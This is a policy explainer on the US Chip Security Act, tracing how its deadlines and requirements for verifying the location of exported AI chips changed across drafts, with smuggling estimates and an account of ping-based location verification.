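# Legal deadlines for location verification on AI chips, and the time it takes to design a chip

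## Why do lawmakers want to know where AI chips are, and what would have to change?

Location verification means obtaining evidence of whether a chip is in a given place after its sale. Since May 2025, members of the US Congress have been trying to require it for the advanced chips that train and run AI systems. Their main bill, the Chip Security Act, would set a deadline for exported AI chips to come with some means of detecting diversion, which is the movement of a chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow. The deadline was at first 180 days after enactment, and later versions made it one year. In early December 2026, negotiators were still working on the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill to which Congress often attaches other measures. On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee,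 backed adding a set of bills on chip sales to China to the NDAA, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The bill's supporters worry that China obtains chips that US law denies it and uses them for weapons, or for AI systems that rival American ones. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), Bill Foster, a Democratic representative and former particle physicist who was then preparing a location bill, said the Chinese military might one day turn out to be designing weapons on large arrays of chips. The success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had added urgency, because the analyst firm SemiAnalysis held that DeepSeek had built its systems with Nvidia chips barred from sale to China. Republicans share the concern. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before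 the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott complaining of smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access to chips, and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, largely agreeing.

### Which chips the United States controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the country's export controls. It first restricted advanced chips as a class in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions a year later. The restrictions are based mainly on a chip's total processing performance, which is roughly the number of operations it can carry out per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Chips that score high enough fall into control class 3A090, and servers or circuit boards that contain them fall into class 4A090. Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 and AMD's MI300X and MI325X all score high enough to be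 controlled.

A company needs a licence from BIS to send one of these chips to certain places. The same applies to anyone abroad who passes the chip on to another country, or to another owner in the same country. The list of places has changed often. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set out a worldwide licensing scheme, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The current list took effect on November 19, 2026. It covers three groups of countries, which include China, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which BIS added because of the risk of diversion. Buyers with US headquarters are largely exempt in those five countries, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

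Knowing which country a chip is in does not show whether it is there legally. Part of the licence requirement depends on where the buyer is headquartered. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that an exporter needs a licence to supply a firm with a Chinese parent company, wherever the firm operates outside the United States. Some powerful chips can also go to China legally. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the United States. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved direct exports of chips in that class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review,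 and kept the presumption for stronger chips. An H200 in Shenzhen may therefore be legal or contraband, so its location is useful only to someone who can compare it with the licence.

### How a chip drops out of sight

BIS can know a good deal about a shipment of chips at the moment of export, but less afterward. Where a sale needs a licence, the application lists the quantity and the end user, and the exporter files shipment details electronically. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the chain of sale. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them. It sells others to server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, or to a handful of large distributors, which pass them to small resellers scattered around the world. Unless Nvidia or the server builder knows that a reseller means to divert the chips, neither is responsible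 for what happens after the resale. However, they may not deliberately ignore warning signs in a transaction, which create a duty to inquire. A foreign reseller remains liable under US law, but BIS can hardly examine its books or warehouse without the local government's help.

BIS's records also don't show whether a customer has resold any of what it received, only the total it has received. The general record-keeping rules do not require an inventory log; only a special class of pre-approved data centres has to keep one and report to BIS twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald add that the bureau is small, that its technology is outdated, and that the $450 million the administration has requested for it for fiscal year 2027 would not fully make up its shortfall in resources.

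Some of the routes are hard to guess. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia within six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in suspect shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This works only for shipments already under suspicion, and only until the chips leave the crate. Nvidia has publicly maintained that it cannot track its products after it sells them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, blamed a "very complicated" supply chain when he testified on December 3, as reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

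### How many chips reach China

There is no longer serious dispute that AI chips are smuggled, but the quantity is much less certain. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time he had acknowledged it, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

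*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling into China. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer B200 counts as more than one. The number of physical chips is smaller, about 466,000. If the median is right, smuggled chips supply roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

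Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. For the export-side estimate, it built a database of diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced that total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and scaled it up for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the China-side estimate, it multiplied the number of grey-market vendors by the chips each one sells in a year and added a share for buyers who bypass such vendors, which gave a median of about 700,000. The published figure combines the two estimates, with more weight on the export side.

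The least certain part of the estimate is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 per cent, with a range from 10 to 80, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are loose analogies. About nine-tenths of the database also comes from two entries, the servers that US prosecutors accuse Super Micro employees of diverting and some 50,000 chips that seem to be missing at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. There are only allegations about where the rest went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

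Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's figure for the same year is 169,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its vendor data from CNAS.

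Customs records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a September 2026 finding that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though two countries' trade statistics can also disagree for reasons other than smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched for individual shipments and identified 50, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on the way to Hong Kong and China. That total is well under one per cent of the Malaysian gap, which suggests that outsiders can trace very little of the traffic shipment by shipment.

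Epoch AI's estimate leaves out chips in data centres outside China that Chinese companies use over the internet. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Location verification would not address remote use, because a chip rented in Malaysia is at its declared location. BIS dealt with remote use separately in its November rule, which BIS (2026) presented as a way to stop companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries.

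### Where a location feature could sit

For smuggled chips, location verification would mainly help enforcers know where to look. "BIS has no idea which chips they should be targeting," Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, told Reuters in 2025. Even a rough, country-level reading would separate chips that are very likely compliant from chips that deserve an investigation. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly concludes that location verification would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs at a feasible price, but that it has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. CSET prefers ping-based location verification, backed by physical inspections. In this method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times its signed reply,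 which limits how far away the chip can be.

Something on or near the chip has to produce that reply. The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), accepts a software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism. An engineer could add a feature at any of six layers, which differ greatly in what anyone can do to them after the sale.

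| Layer | What it consists of | Can it change after sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre software | Programs that hand out work to the chips and monitor them | Yes, whenever the operator likes |
| Driver | Software on the server's main processor through which other programs use the AI chip | Yes, if the operator installs an update |
| Firmware | Low-level code that runs on the chip's built-in controllers | Usually, with an update from the chipmaker |
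| Circuits | The transistors and wiring of the chip itself | No |
| Package | The housing that joins the chip to its memory and its outside connections | No, for practical purposes |
| Server | The board, casing, network cards and any device bolted on | Yes, but someone has to get to the machine |

Location checks that are easy for a chipmaker to change can also be easy for a smuggler to defeat. Whoever runs a data centre controls its software and drivers, and a smuggler in that position could alter either to report a false place. Firmware is harder to tamper with, because AI chips generally accept only firmware that carries the maker's digital signature, but the owner can still decline an update or keep the machine off the internet. A tracker on the server works only until somebody unscrews it or moves the chips to another server. Checks built into the chip's circuits would resist nearly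 all of these tactics, but the chipmaker couldn't easily change them either.

The layers also depend on one another. A ping reply counts as evidence only if the chip can prove that the reply came from it and not from another machine. It does this through a procedure called attestation, which uses a secret key stored in a protected part of the chip's circuits. A chip made with such a key may need only new firmware or a new driver to answer pings, but no update can give an equally secure key to a chip made without one. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), judged a software-only version feasible and relatively cheap in the near future.

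### From architecture to shipment

A new circuit has to be included from the start of a chip's development. In the architecture stage, engineers decide what the chip will do and which large blocks it will contain, including any security controller. In the design stage, they turn the plan into circuits, check them in simulation and draw the final layout. At tape-out, they send the finished layout to the factory. Changing the circuits after that requires new masks, the stencils the factory uses to print patterns on silicon, and a corrected version made this way is called a respin. During fabrication, the factory prints the patterns on round wafers that each hold many chips. Packaging joins the separated chips to their memory and connections, testing removes the faulty ones, and the rest are shipped to server builders and then to data centres. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification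 Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies that wanted to guard this path used to post employees at the factory to watch a production run and follow every sealed crate to its destination, which was expensive.

After tape-out, a chipmaker can still write firmware, and after shipment it can offer updates, but it can't change the circuits without paying for a respin. The Chip Security Act's deadline runs from the day the bill becomes law, however far along the next chips are. Some chips that ship on the day of the deadline may therefore have circuits that were final before Congress voted. For those chips, compliance may depend on whether firmware, software or inspections can meet the requirement without new silicon.

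## What deadlines have the bills set, and how did they change?

The Chip Security Act began as a pair of bills in May 2025. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, leads the Senate bill, S. 1705. Bill Huizenga, a Republican representative from Michigan, introduced its House companion, H.R. 3447, on May 15. The House text has since gone through at least four more versions, and the first deadline has roughly doubled, from 180 days after enactment to one year. The requirement due by that deadline has changed even more. The first version would have required every exported chip to have a feature for verifying its location, while the latest would allow the Commerce Department to accept a periodic count of the chips in a data centre.

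### The 180-day version

Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* gave Commerce 180 days to require every covered chip to be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before it was exported, re-exported to another country, or transferred within a foreign country. The bill defined a chip security mechanism as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism, and gave no examples. Engineers could have chosen any of these, as long as the mechanism came with the product and verified location.

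In this version and every later one, the deadline applies to Commerce, not to chipmakers. Chipmakers have no new technical duty until Commerce imposes one, and the bill has no fallback rule that would take effect if Commerce were late. The requirement applies only to future movements of chips, so a chip already abroad needs no mechanism while it stays with the same user. But reselling it can count as a controlled transfer, and the bill does not exempt chips made before it became law. An H100 sold in 2023 could therefore come under the rule years later, even though its circuits cannot be changed.

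A reporting rule, which needed no new technology, was due on the same day. Commerce had to require licence holders to report promptly any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with.

Stronger measures, which the bill called secondary mechanisms, would come later. Commerce had one year to assess what to add. The bill as introduced, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies as *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), required the assessment to include methods to prevent tampering, verify what kind of computing a chip is doing, and change how a chip works after someone acquires it illegally. If Commerce judged any mechanism appropriate, it had to require it within two years of completing the assessment, so the latest possible date was three years after enactment.

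### Five texts in thirteen months

The one-year deadline first appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft substitute dated July 15, 2025. A substitute replaces the whole text of a bill, and this one marks its changes from the original. At the end of August, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) proposed adding much the same language to that year's NDAA. The amendment was plainly unfinished, as it is labeled "Discussion Draft" and contains a bracketed note that reads, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

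In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further rewrite, and in June Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the next NDAA. The table compares the main terms.

| Version | Primary requirement due | Mechanisms that count | Enhanced mechanisms | Limit on hardware mandates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 3447, May 2025 | 180 days | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism that implements location verification | Assessment within one year; Commerce **shall** require suitable ones within two more | None |
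| Draft substitute, July 2025 | One year | Audits, certifications by US companies, pings, or other means of geolocation | Assessment within two years; Commerce **shall** require suitable ones within two more | No direction to mandate a "hardware-based" location mechanism |
| NDAA amendment, August 2025 | One year | The same | The same | The same |
| Committee text, March 2026 | One year | Audits, pings and other means of detecting diversion | Assessment within two years; Commerce **may** require suitable ones within two more | Drafts before and after it both contain one |
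| NDAA amendment, June 28, 2026 | One year, after a report and a proposed rule | Audits, attestations by US companies or others that Commerce trusts, pings, or other means of showing that a chip was not diverted | The same as March 2026 | No direction to mandate a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware |

The bills' texts give no reason for choosing one year. Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, produced the longer periods. Huizenga's account is compatible with that but less pointed. He credited both industry feedback and technical help from the Trump administration in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

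### From a feature on the chip to a way of accounting for it

The July 2025 draft changed "outfitted with" to "secured by". Outfitting a product means putting something on or in it, but a guard, a contract or an inspection can secure it from outside. The same draft added a list of mechanisms that count, two of which need nothing on the chip. Without that list, the new verb might have meant little.

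The listed mechanisms include a periodic audit or inventory at the customer's approved site, and a periodic certification by a US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that all its chips are accounted for. Commerce can accept the certification only if the company keeps continuous and sufficiently secure control of the chips. The list also includes ping-based location verification, which uses a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware. The last item covers any other mechanism that Commerce finds convincing.

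Rehman points out that Commerce chooses among the options. A chipmaker cannot pick the cheapest one itself. The June 2026 amendment lets Commerce set different mechanisms for different regions and parties, so it could accept attestations from a large American cloud company and require pings from a small reseller in a country where diversion is common. It could also require pings from everyone, or from nobody. Congress would set a deadline without deciding how much engineering must be done by then.

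Later drafts also changed what the mechanism must verify. Both 2025 drafts required location verification, but by March 2026 the mechanism instead had to allow reliable verification of whether someone had illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". The June text, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), defines this as any country under a US arms embargo, including China, or any other country that Commerce names.

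Showing that a chip is outside certain countries is easier than showing where it is. If a chip licensed for a data centre in Malaysia turns up in Thailand, a location feature of the kind required in May 2025 should have revealed the move. Under the June 2026 text, a mechanism could be adequate without revealing it, provided it showed that the chip was not in China or another listed country. Pings are well suited to this kind of country-level evidence.

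The earlier drafts accepted attestations only from US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries. The June text also accepts them from any entity that Commerce considers reliable, which could include a foreign cloud provider. The June text covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres, and excludes ordinary central processors and chips whose main function is to route network traffic.

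Some revisions weakened the bill, but one gave Commerce more power to collect information. The May 2025 version let Commerce keep a record of where each exported chip was and who was using it, but Commerce could require the necessary information only from licence holders. The June 2026 version extends that power to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips. Commerce still doesn't have to keep the record, which Rehman considers a mistake.

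The duty to report problems has become weaker. The May 2025 text required licence holders to report suspected diversion and tampering. The March 2026 text required a final rule "that includes" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Under the June text, the final rule "may include" that duty. If the rule leaves it out, an exporter might not have to report that a chip has stopped answering pings, although its licence could still require it to.

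### "Feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment"

In every version, Commerce must impose the primary requirement using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". The wording is nearly identical throughout, except that the August 2025 amendment uses "technology" instead of "techniques".

The phrase refers to the day the bill becomes law, not the day the requirement falls due. If the president signed the bill on December 31, 2026, Commerce would write its rule during 2027 but judge feasibility as of the day of signature. A technique that engineers first got working in the summer of 2027 would fall outside the primary duty, even if it were ready before the deadline. The move from 180 days to one year therefore gives the government longer to write rules and companies longer to deploy techniques they already know how to use, but it does not let Commerce demand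 more advanced technology.

If no chip in production contains a certain circuit, and adding it would take years, it is hard to argue that chipmakers could feasibly have used it on the day of enactment. The May 2025 bill did not explicitly limit hardware mandates, but this phrase already came close to doing so. It is also the best reason in the bill's text to doubt that the original 180-day deadline required anyone to redesign a chip.

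"Feasible" is open to interpretation. It could mean that somebody has demonstrated a technique on real chips or, more strictly, that a chipmaker can deploy it across all its products and maintain it for customers. A ping system might meet only the first standard. It might also be feasible for Nvidia, whose recent chips already have the necessary security features, but not for a smaller competitor. "Appropriate" is even less precise, and leaves Commerce to weigh cost, privacy and the burden on customers.

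Companies would have limited ability to challenge Commerce's answer in court. The June 2026 amendment applies section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual rules for judicial review of federal agencies.

The original bill required Commerce to mandate location verification for every covered chip, but only with feasible techniques. It did not make clear whether Commerce should block a product's export or exempt it from the mandate if no technique was feasible. The later versions largely avoid this problem, because an inspector can count a chip even if its circuits cannot verify its location.

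Both texts also qualify the duty. In the March 2026 text, it applies "to the maximum extent practicable". In the June text, it applies only as far as it is consistent with recommendations that Commerce must first send to Congress. Those recommendations must be effective against smuggling, technically feasible, cost-effective and compatible with US technological leadership. In effect, Commerce would write the report that limits its own duty. If the report recommended only audits and attestations, a rule requiring only those would probably satisfy the statute.

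### What the hardware limit does

The July and August 2025 drafts added a provision that they would not direct Commerce to mandate a "hardware-based" location verification mechanism. That wording was clumsy, because nearly every secure mechanism depends on hardware to some extent. Even a firmware ping system relies on the chip's built-in key, so a chipmaker might have argued that such a system was hardware-based and that the bill did not require it.

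The June 2026 amendment sets a more sensible limit. It does not direct Commerce to mandate a location verification mechanism that "requires physical changes to hardware". The mandate could clearly include a firmware update that uses a key already in the chip, but not a new circuit. The text leaves unclear whether an extra device bolted to the server would also count as a physical change.

The provision is a rule of construction, an instruction about how to read the rest of the text, and it governs only what the section *directs* Commerce to do. It does not forbid Commerce to require new hardware under a power that the section leaves to its discretion. It also covers only location verification, so it would not apply to a circuit that made tampering harder but did not itself verify location. A chipmaker would no doubt reply that Congress had shown it did not want redesigned chips. That argument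 hardly matters for the one-year requirement, because the feasibility clause leads to the same result, but it could matter a good deal for enhanced mechanisms, which have no such clause.

Under the same list of limits, the June text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, which disables a chip, or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. It also does not direct Commerce to apply the requirements to a factory that makes chips to another company's design, or to chips inside the United States.

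### The calendar in the June 2026 text

The earlier bills set a single deadline for the primary requirement. The June amendment adds steps between enactment and the deadline. Commerce would have to begin assessing possible mechanisms on the day of enactment, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments, industry and outside experts. It would report to Congress within 210 days, name the mechanisms it intended to propose, and set out a plan for introducing them. A proposed rule would be due within 270 days, and the final rule and the requirement itself within one year.

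The table shows the latest dates if the bill became law on December 31, 2026.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce begins its assessment | Day of enactment | December 31, 2026 |
| Report to Congress on mechanisms | 210 days | July 29, 2027 |
| Proposed rule | 270 days | September 27, 2027 |
| Final rule and primary requirement | One year | December 31, 2027 |
| First assessment of enhancements, with a report | Two years | December 31, 2028 |
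| Enhanced mechanisms based on that assessment | Two years after the assessment | December 31, 2030 |

Under the May 2025 bill, the primary requirement would have been due on June 29, 2027. The June 2026 text delays it by about six months, but chipmakers would not have the whole year to prepare for a known rule. If Commerce used all the time allowed, they would learn its preferred mechanisms 155 days before the requirement was due and see a proposed rule only 95 days before. The final rule could arrive on the last day, and the amendment does not guarantee a transition period after it, although Commerce could presumably include one in the rule.

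A chipmaker that waited for the report before starting work would therefore have less than the original 180 days. The original version was little better in this respect, since it did not require Commerce to publish a draft. Still, the one-year figure overstates the time available for engineering. A company that wanted a ping system ready at the end of 2027 would need to start before it knew whether Commerce would ask for one.

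Commerce could act before any of these deadlines, and Rehman, who is worried about how quickly AI is advancing, urges readers to press for that.

### Four years for stronger mechanisms

The primary requirement relies on existing techniques, so any demand for better ones would have to come through what the later texts call enhanced mechanisms. Revisions to the bill delayed the provisions for these mechanisms and made them less binding.

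The May 2025 bill gave Commerce one year for the assessment and two more to impose any requirements it found appropriate. On the assumed calendar, the final deadline would have been the end of 2029. The July draft allowed two years for the assessment, which moved the final deadline to the end of 2030. Both that draft and the August amendment made the report on the assessment's results due after one year, a year before the assessment itself. The June 2026 text makes the assessment and the report due after two years.

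The July draft also shortened the list of things to study by removing methods of verifying a chip's workload and of altering illegally acquired chips. It directed Commerce to develop incentives for industry to adopt improvements, possibly including faster licensing. Drafts through August still required Commerce to impose appropriate mechanisms. The March 2026 text changed "shall" to "may", so Commerce could complete the assessment, conclude that a stronger mechanism was appropriate, and still decline to require it.

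With the change from "shall" to "may", the two-year limit is no longer a deadline for action and looks more like a period after which this particular power could lapse. However, the June text requires new assessments each year for three years after the first. If each one starts its own two-year period, which the wording allows but does not make explicit, Commerce could still be imposing enhanced mechanisms at the end of 2033.

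New circuits would be most plausible at this later stage. No clause limits it to techniques available on the day of enactment, and four years is long enough to affect products still in planning. But a chipmaker has no guarantee that a requirement will come, so it has less reason to spend money and chip area on new circuits in advance.

### The waiver

The June 2026 amendment also lets Commerce waive any of the section's requirements, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments. To do so, it must determine that chip security mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security interests. It must also find that its existing export-control powers have not dealt adequately with foreign chips that escape the requirements. The amendment appears to require all three conditions.

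Commerce would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before using the waiver and supply detailed quantitative analysis. Congress would not have to approve the waiver, and the text does not limit how long it could last. The 2025 drafts required only seven days' notice but allowed a waiver only after Commerce had issued a Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology.

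This waiver addresses the concern that foreign buyers will switch to rival chips that have no tracking. It is not a general extension for companies that cannot finish in time. A chipmaker might argue that an impossible deadline makes it less competitive, but it would still have to meet the other conditions. The feasibility clause and Commerce's choice of mechanisms offer easier ways to get relief from the deadline.

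### Other proposals for AI chips

Bill Foster is now the Democratic co-lead on Huizenga's bill, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), but his original plan was more demanding. Reuters reported in May 2025 that his intended bill would give Commerce six months to write rules for tracking chips, to confirm that they were where their licences allowed, and for preventing chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed.

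The second idea, a chip that must check for permission before it boots, requires far more of the chip than location verification does. A location ping can fail without affecting the computer, and an investigator can then find out whether the cause was smuggling or a broken network connection. A fault in the permission check could shut down a lawful customer's machine. A six-month deadline for writing the rules is also different from one for putting the technology into products.

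The part of the original Chip Security Act closest to Foster's plan was the instruction to study ways of altering illegally acquired chips. The July 2025 draft moved the bill further from his plan by removing that instruction and adding the language on kill switches. Foster has also announced a bill that would extend licensing from the export of AI chips to their operation.

The AI Overwatch Act, also part of the current negotiations, would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. A sales ban needs no engineering before it takes effect, but it would give smugglers more to gain and so make a working way to detect diversion more useful.

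### Where the bill stands

Huizenga tried to use the NDAA to make the Chip Security Act law in 2025 but failed, and the bill was still before the House Foreign Affairs Committee the following spring. The committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Huizenga's press release *UNANIMOUS*. The bill then went to the full House, Ripon Advance reported in *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The unanimous vote shows broad support for the revised text, which includes audits and a one-year deadline, but it does not show whether the committee would have backed the 180-day version.

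Huizenga's June amendment gave the proposal a possible second route into law, through the NDAA. Submitting an amendment does not put it into the bill, because the Rules Committee decides which amendments the House may consider on the floor. By mid-July there was a move to include three export-control measures aimed at China, which Beijing denounced (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The House passed its NDAA, H.R. 8800, on July 22 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). It is unclear whether that version contained Huizenga's amendment.

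In October, there were two versions of the defence bill, one passed by the House and one by the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). A month later, the Chip Security Act was still only under consideration for the Senate's version, along with two other chip-security bills, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

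Two House committees interviewed Jensen Huang on December 1, two days before his Senate testimony. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) connects the renewed interest in chip legislation with the controversy around him. By December 3, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the NDAA, apparently the same three that were under discussion in November. Tim Scott endorsed the package that day, and according to Faisal, his was the last approval it needed.

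As of December 5, negotiators had not published a final text. Faisal cites a Bloomberg report that it could appear within days, and Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century. Until the final text appears, negotiators could still shorten the periods in the June amendment, restore "shall", or drop the intermediate steps, though every version since July 2025 has given Commerce one year for the primary requirement.

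## How can a chip already in production show where it is?

In every version of the Chip Security Act, the first requirement depends on which techniques are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. Among location features, ping-based location verification comes closest to meeting that test. A trusted landmark server times a chip's reply to calculate the maximum distance between them. This is often enough to show that a chip is not in China, though not to identify its address or even its city.

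### Why GPS and IP addresses are not enough

GPS is much more precise, with an error of 3 to 100 metres in most cases, according to IAPS. But AI chips have no antennas for it, and satellite signals often can't get through data centre walls, as AI Frontiers notes. GPS also relies on the chip to report its own position, from signals that are cheap to imitate. A later IAPS proposal for putting location verification into practice suggests adding authenticated signals from Galileo, the European satellite system, at sites close to a restricted country. Owners would have to install antennas at those sites.

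Databases can match an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, to a place without any new equipment on the chip's side. But the address belongs to the connection, which the chip's owner chooses. IETF's *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, an expired proposal to the internet's main standards body, describes this kind of location data as easily spoofed. Comparing the address with a ping is still useful, because an investigator can ask about the discrepancy if the address points to one country and the ping's timing fits only another.

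With a ping, the landmark server does the measuring, so nobody has to trust the owner to report a position.

### A signed reply against the clock

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the basic exchange between a landmark server and a chip. Spelled out, it has three steps:

1. The server generates a random number that it has never used before, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
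2. The chip uses its secret key to compute a digital signature on that number, and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, then checks the signature against the chip's public certificate.

The random number has to be new each time. Otherwise, somebody could record a valid reply and send it again after moving the chip. The signature shows which chip replied, and the time the reply takes sets an upper limit on how far away that chip was.

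Most AI chips cannot exchange these messages on their own, because the server's main processor handles the internet connection and passes messages to and from the chip. The later IAPS proposal therefore requires that the processor only relay the chip's signed messages and never have access to the credentials needed to produce them. If the processor could answer for the chip, the timing would show where the processor was rather than the chip. This matters less in newer products that house the two together, since they can't be far apart.

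In the same proposal, the chip first opens an encrypted connection to one landmark, which shares the chip's network address with other landmarks near the chip's claimed location. Each of them then pings the chip, typically 20 times, and keeps only the shortest response time. Congestion and detours can only delay a reply, so the shortest time is the closest to pure travel time.

### From milliseconds to kilometres

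Let *t* be the time between sending the message and receiving the reply, and *v* the speed of the signal. The chip's distance *d* from the landmark then satisfies

*d* ≤ *v* · *t* / 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 100 km.

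Signals travel faster through air or space than through fibre, at nearly 300,000 km per second, the speed of light in a vacuum. A stricter test uses that higher speed and allows 150 km for each millisecond of round-trip time. No signal can travel faster, so if the reply really came from the chip, the chip was within that distance.

If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 2 ms, the chip is at most 200 km away by the fibre bound and 300 km by the vacuum bound. The nearest part of mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so by either bound the chip cannot be there. The table gives the result for other reply times.

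| Round trip to Singapore | Fibre bound | Vacuum bound | Rules out mainland China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ms | 50 km | 75 km | Yes |
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only by the fibre bound |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km | 7,500 km | No |

The 2 ms reply cannot show whether the chip is in Singapore or in the Malaysian state of Johor, which lies just across a narrow strait, well inside both circles. The reply would prove that the chip was in Singapore only if the whole circle fit inside the country, which would require a round trip of roughly a tenth of a millisecond. Equipment inside the data centre could easily add that much delay. A second landmark in Johor would shrink the area where the chip might be, but could hardly make that area end at the border.

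How much a ping's imprecision matters depends on the rule. A licence for a data centre in Singapore doesn't cover one in Johor, and a ping could miss a chip's move between them. The June 2026 text of the bill covers only diversion to China and other listed countries, and a 2 ms reply would show that the chip isn't in China.

IAPS tried the method on real connection times between cities, with an imagined landmark in Osaka. A ping to a data centre in Tokyo took about 9.3 ms there and back, which gives a fibre bound of 933 km, too short to reach China. A ping to Shanghai took about 48.5 ms, which gives 4,848 km, so a chip there could not pass as one in Japan on this reading. The vacuum bound widens the Tokyo chip's circle to about 1,400 km, which takes in Shanghai, so an honest Japanese customer would fail the test. From its own trials with real connection times, IAPS suspects that the vacuum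 bound would fail legitimate chips quite often, perhaps more than half the time. It suggests that allowing for each landmark's usual delays might reduce these failures somewhat, but says the problem needs further work.

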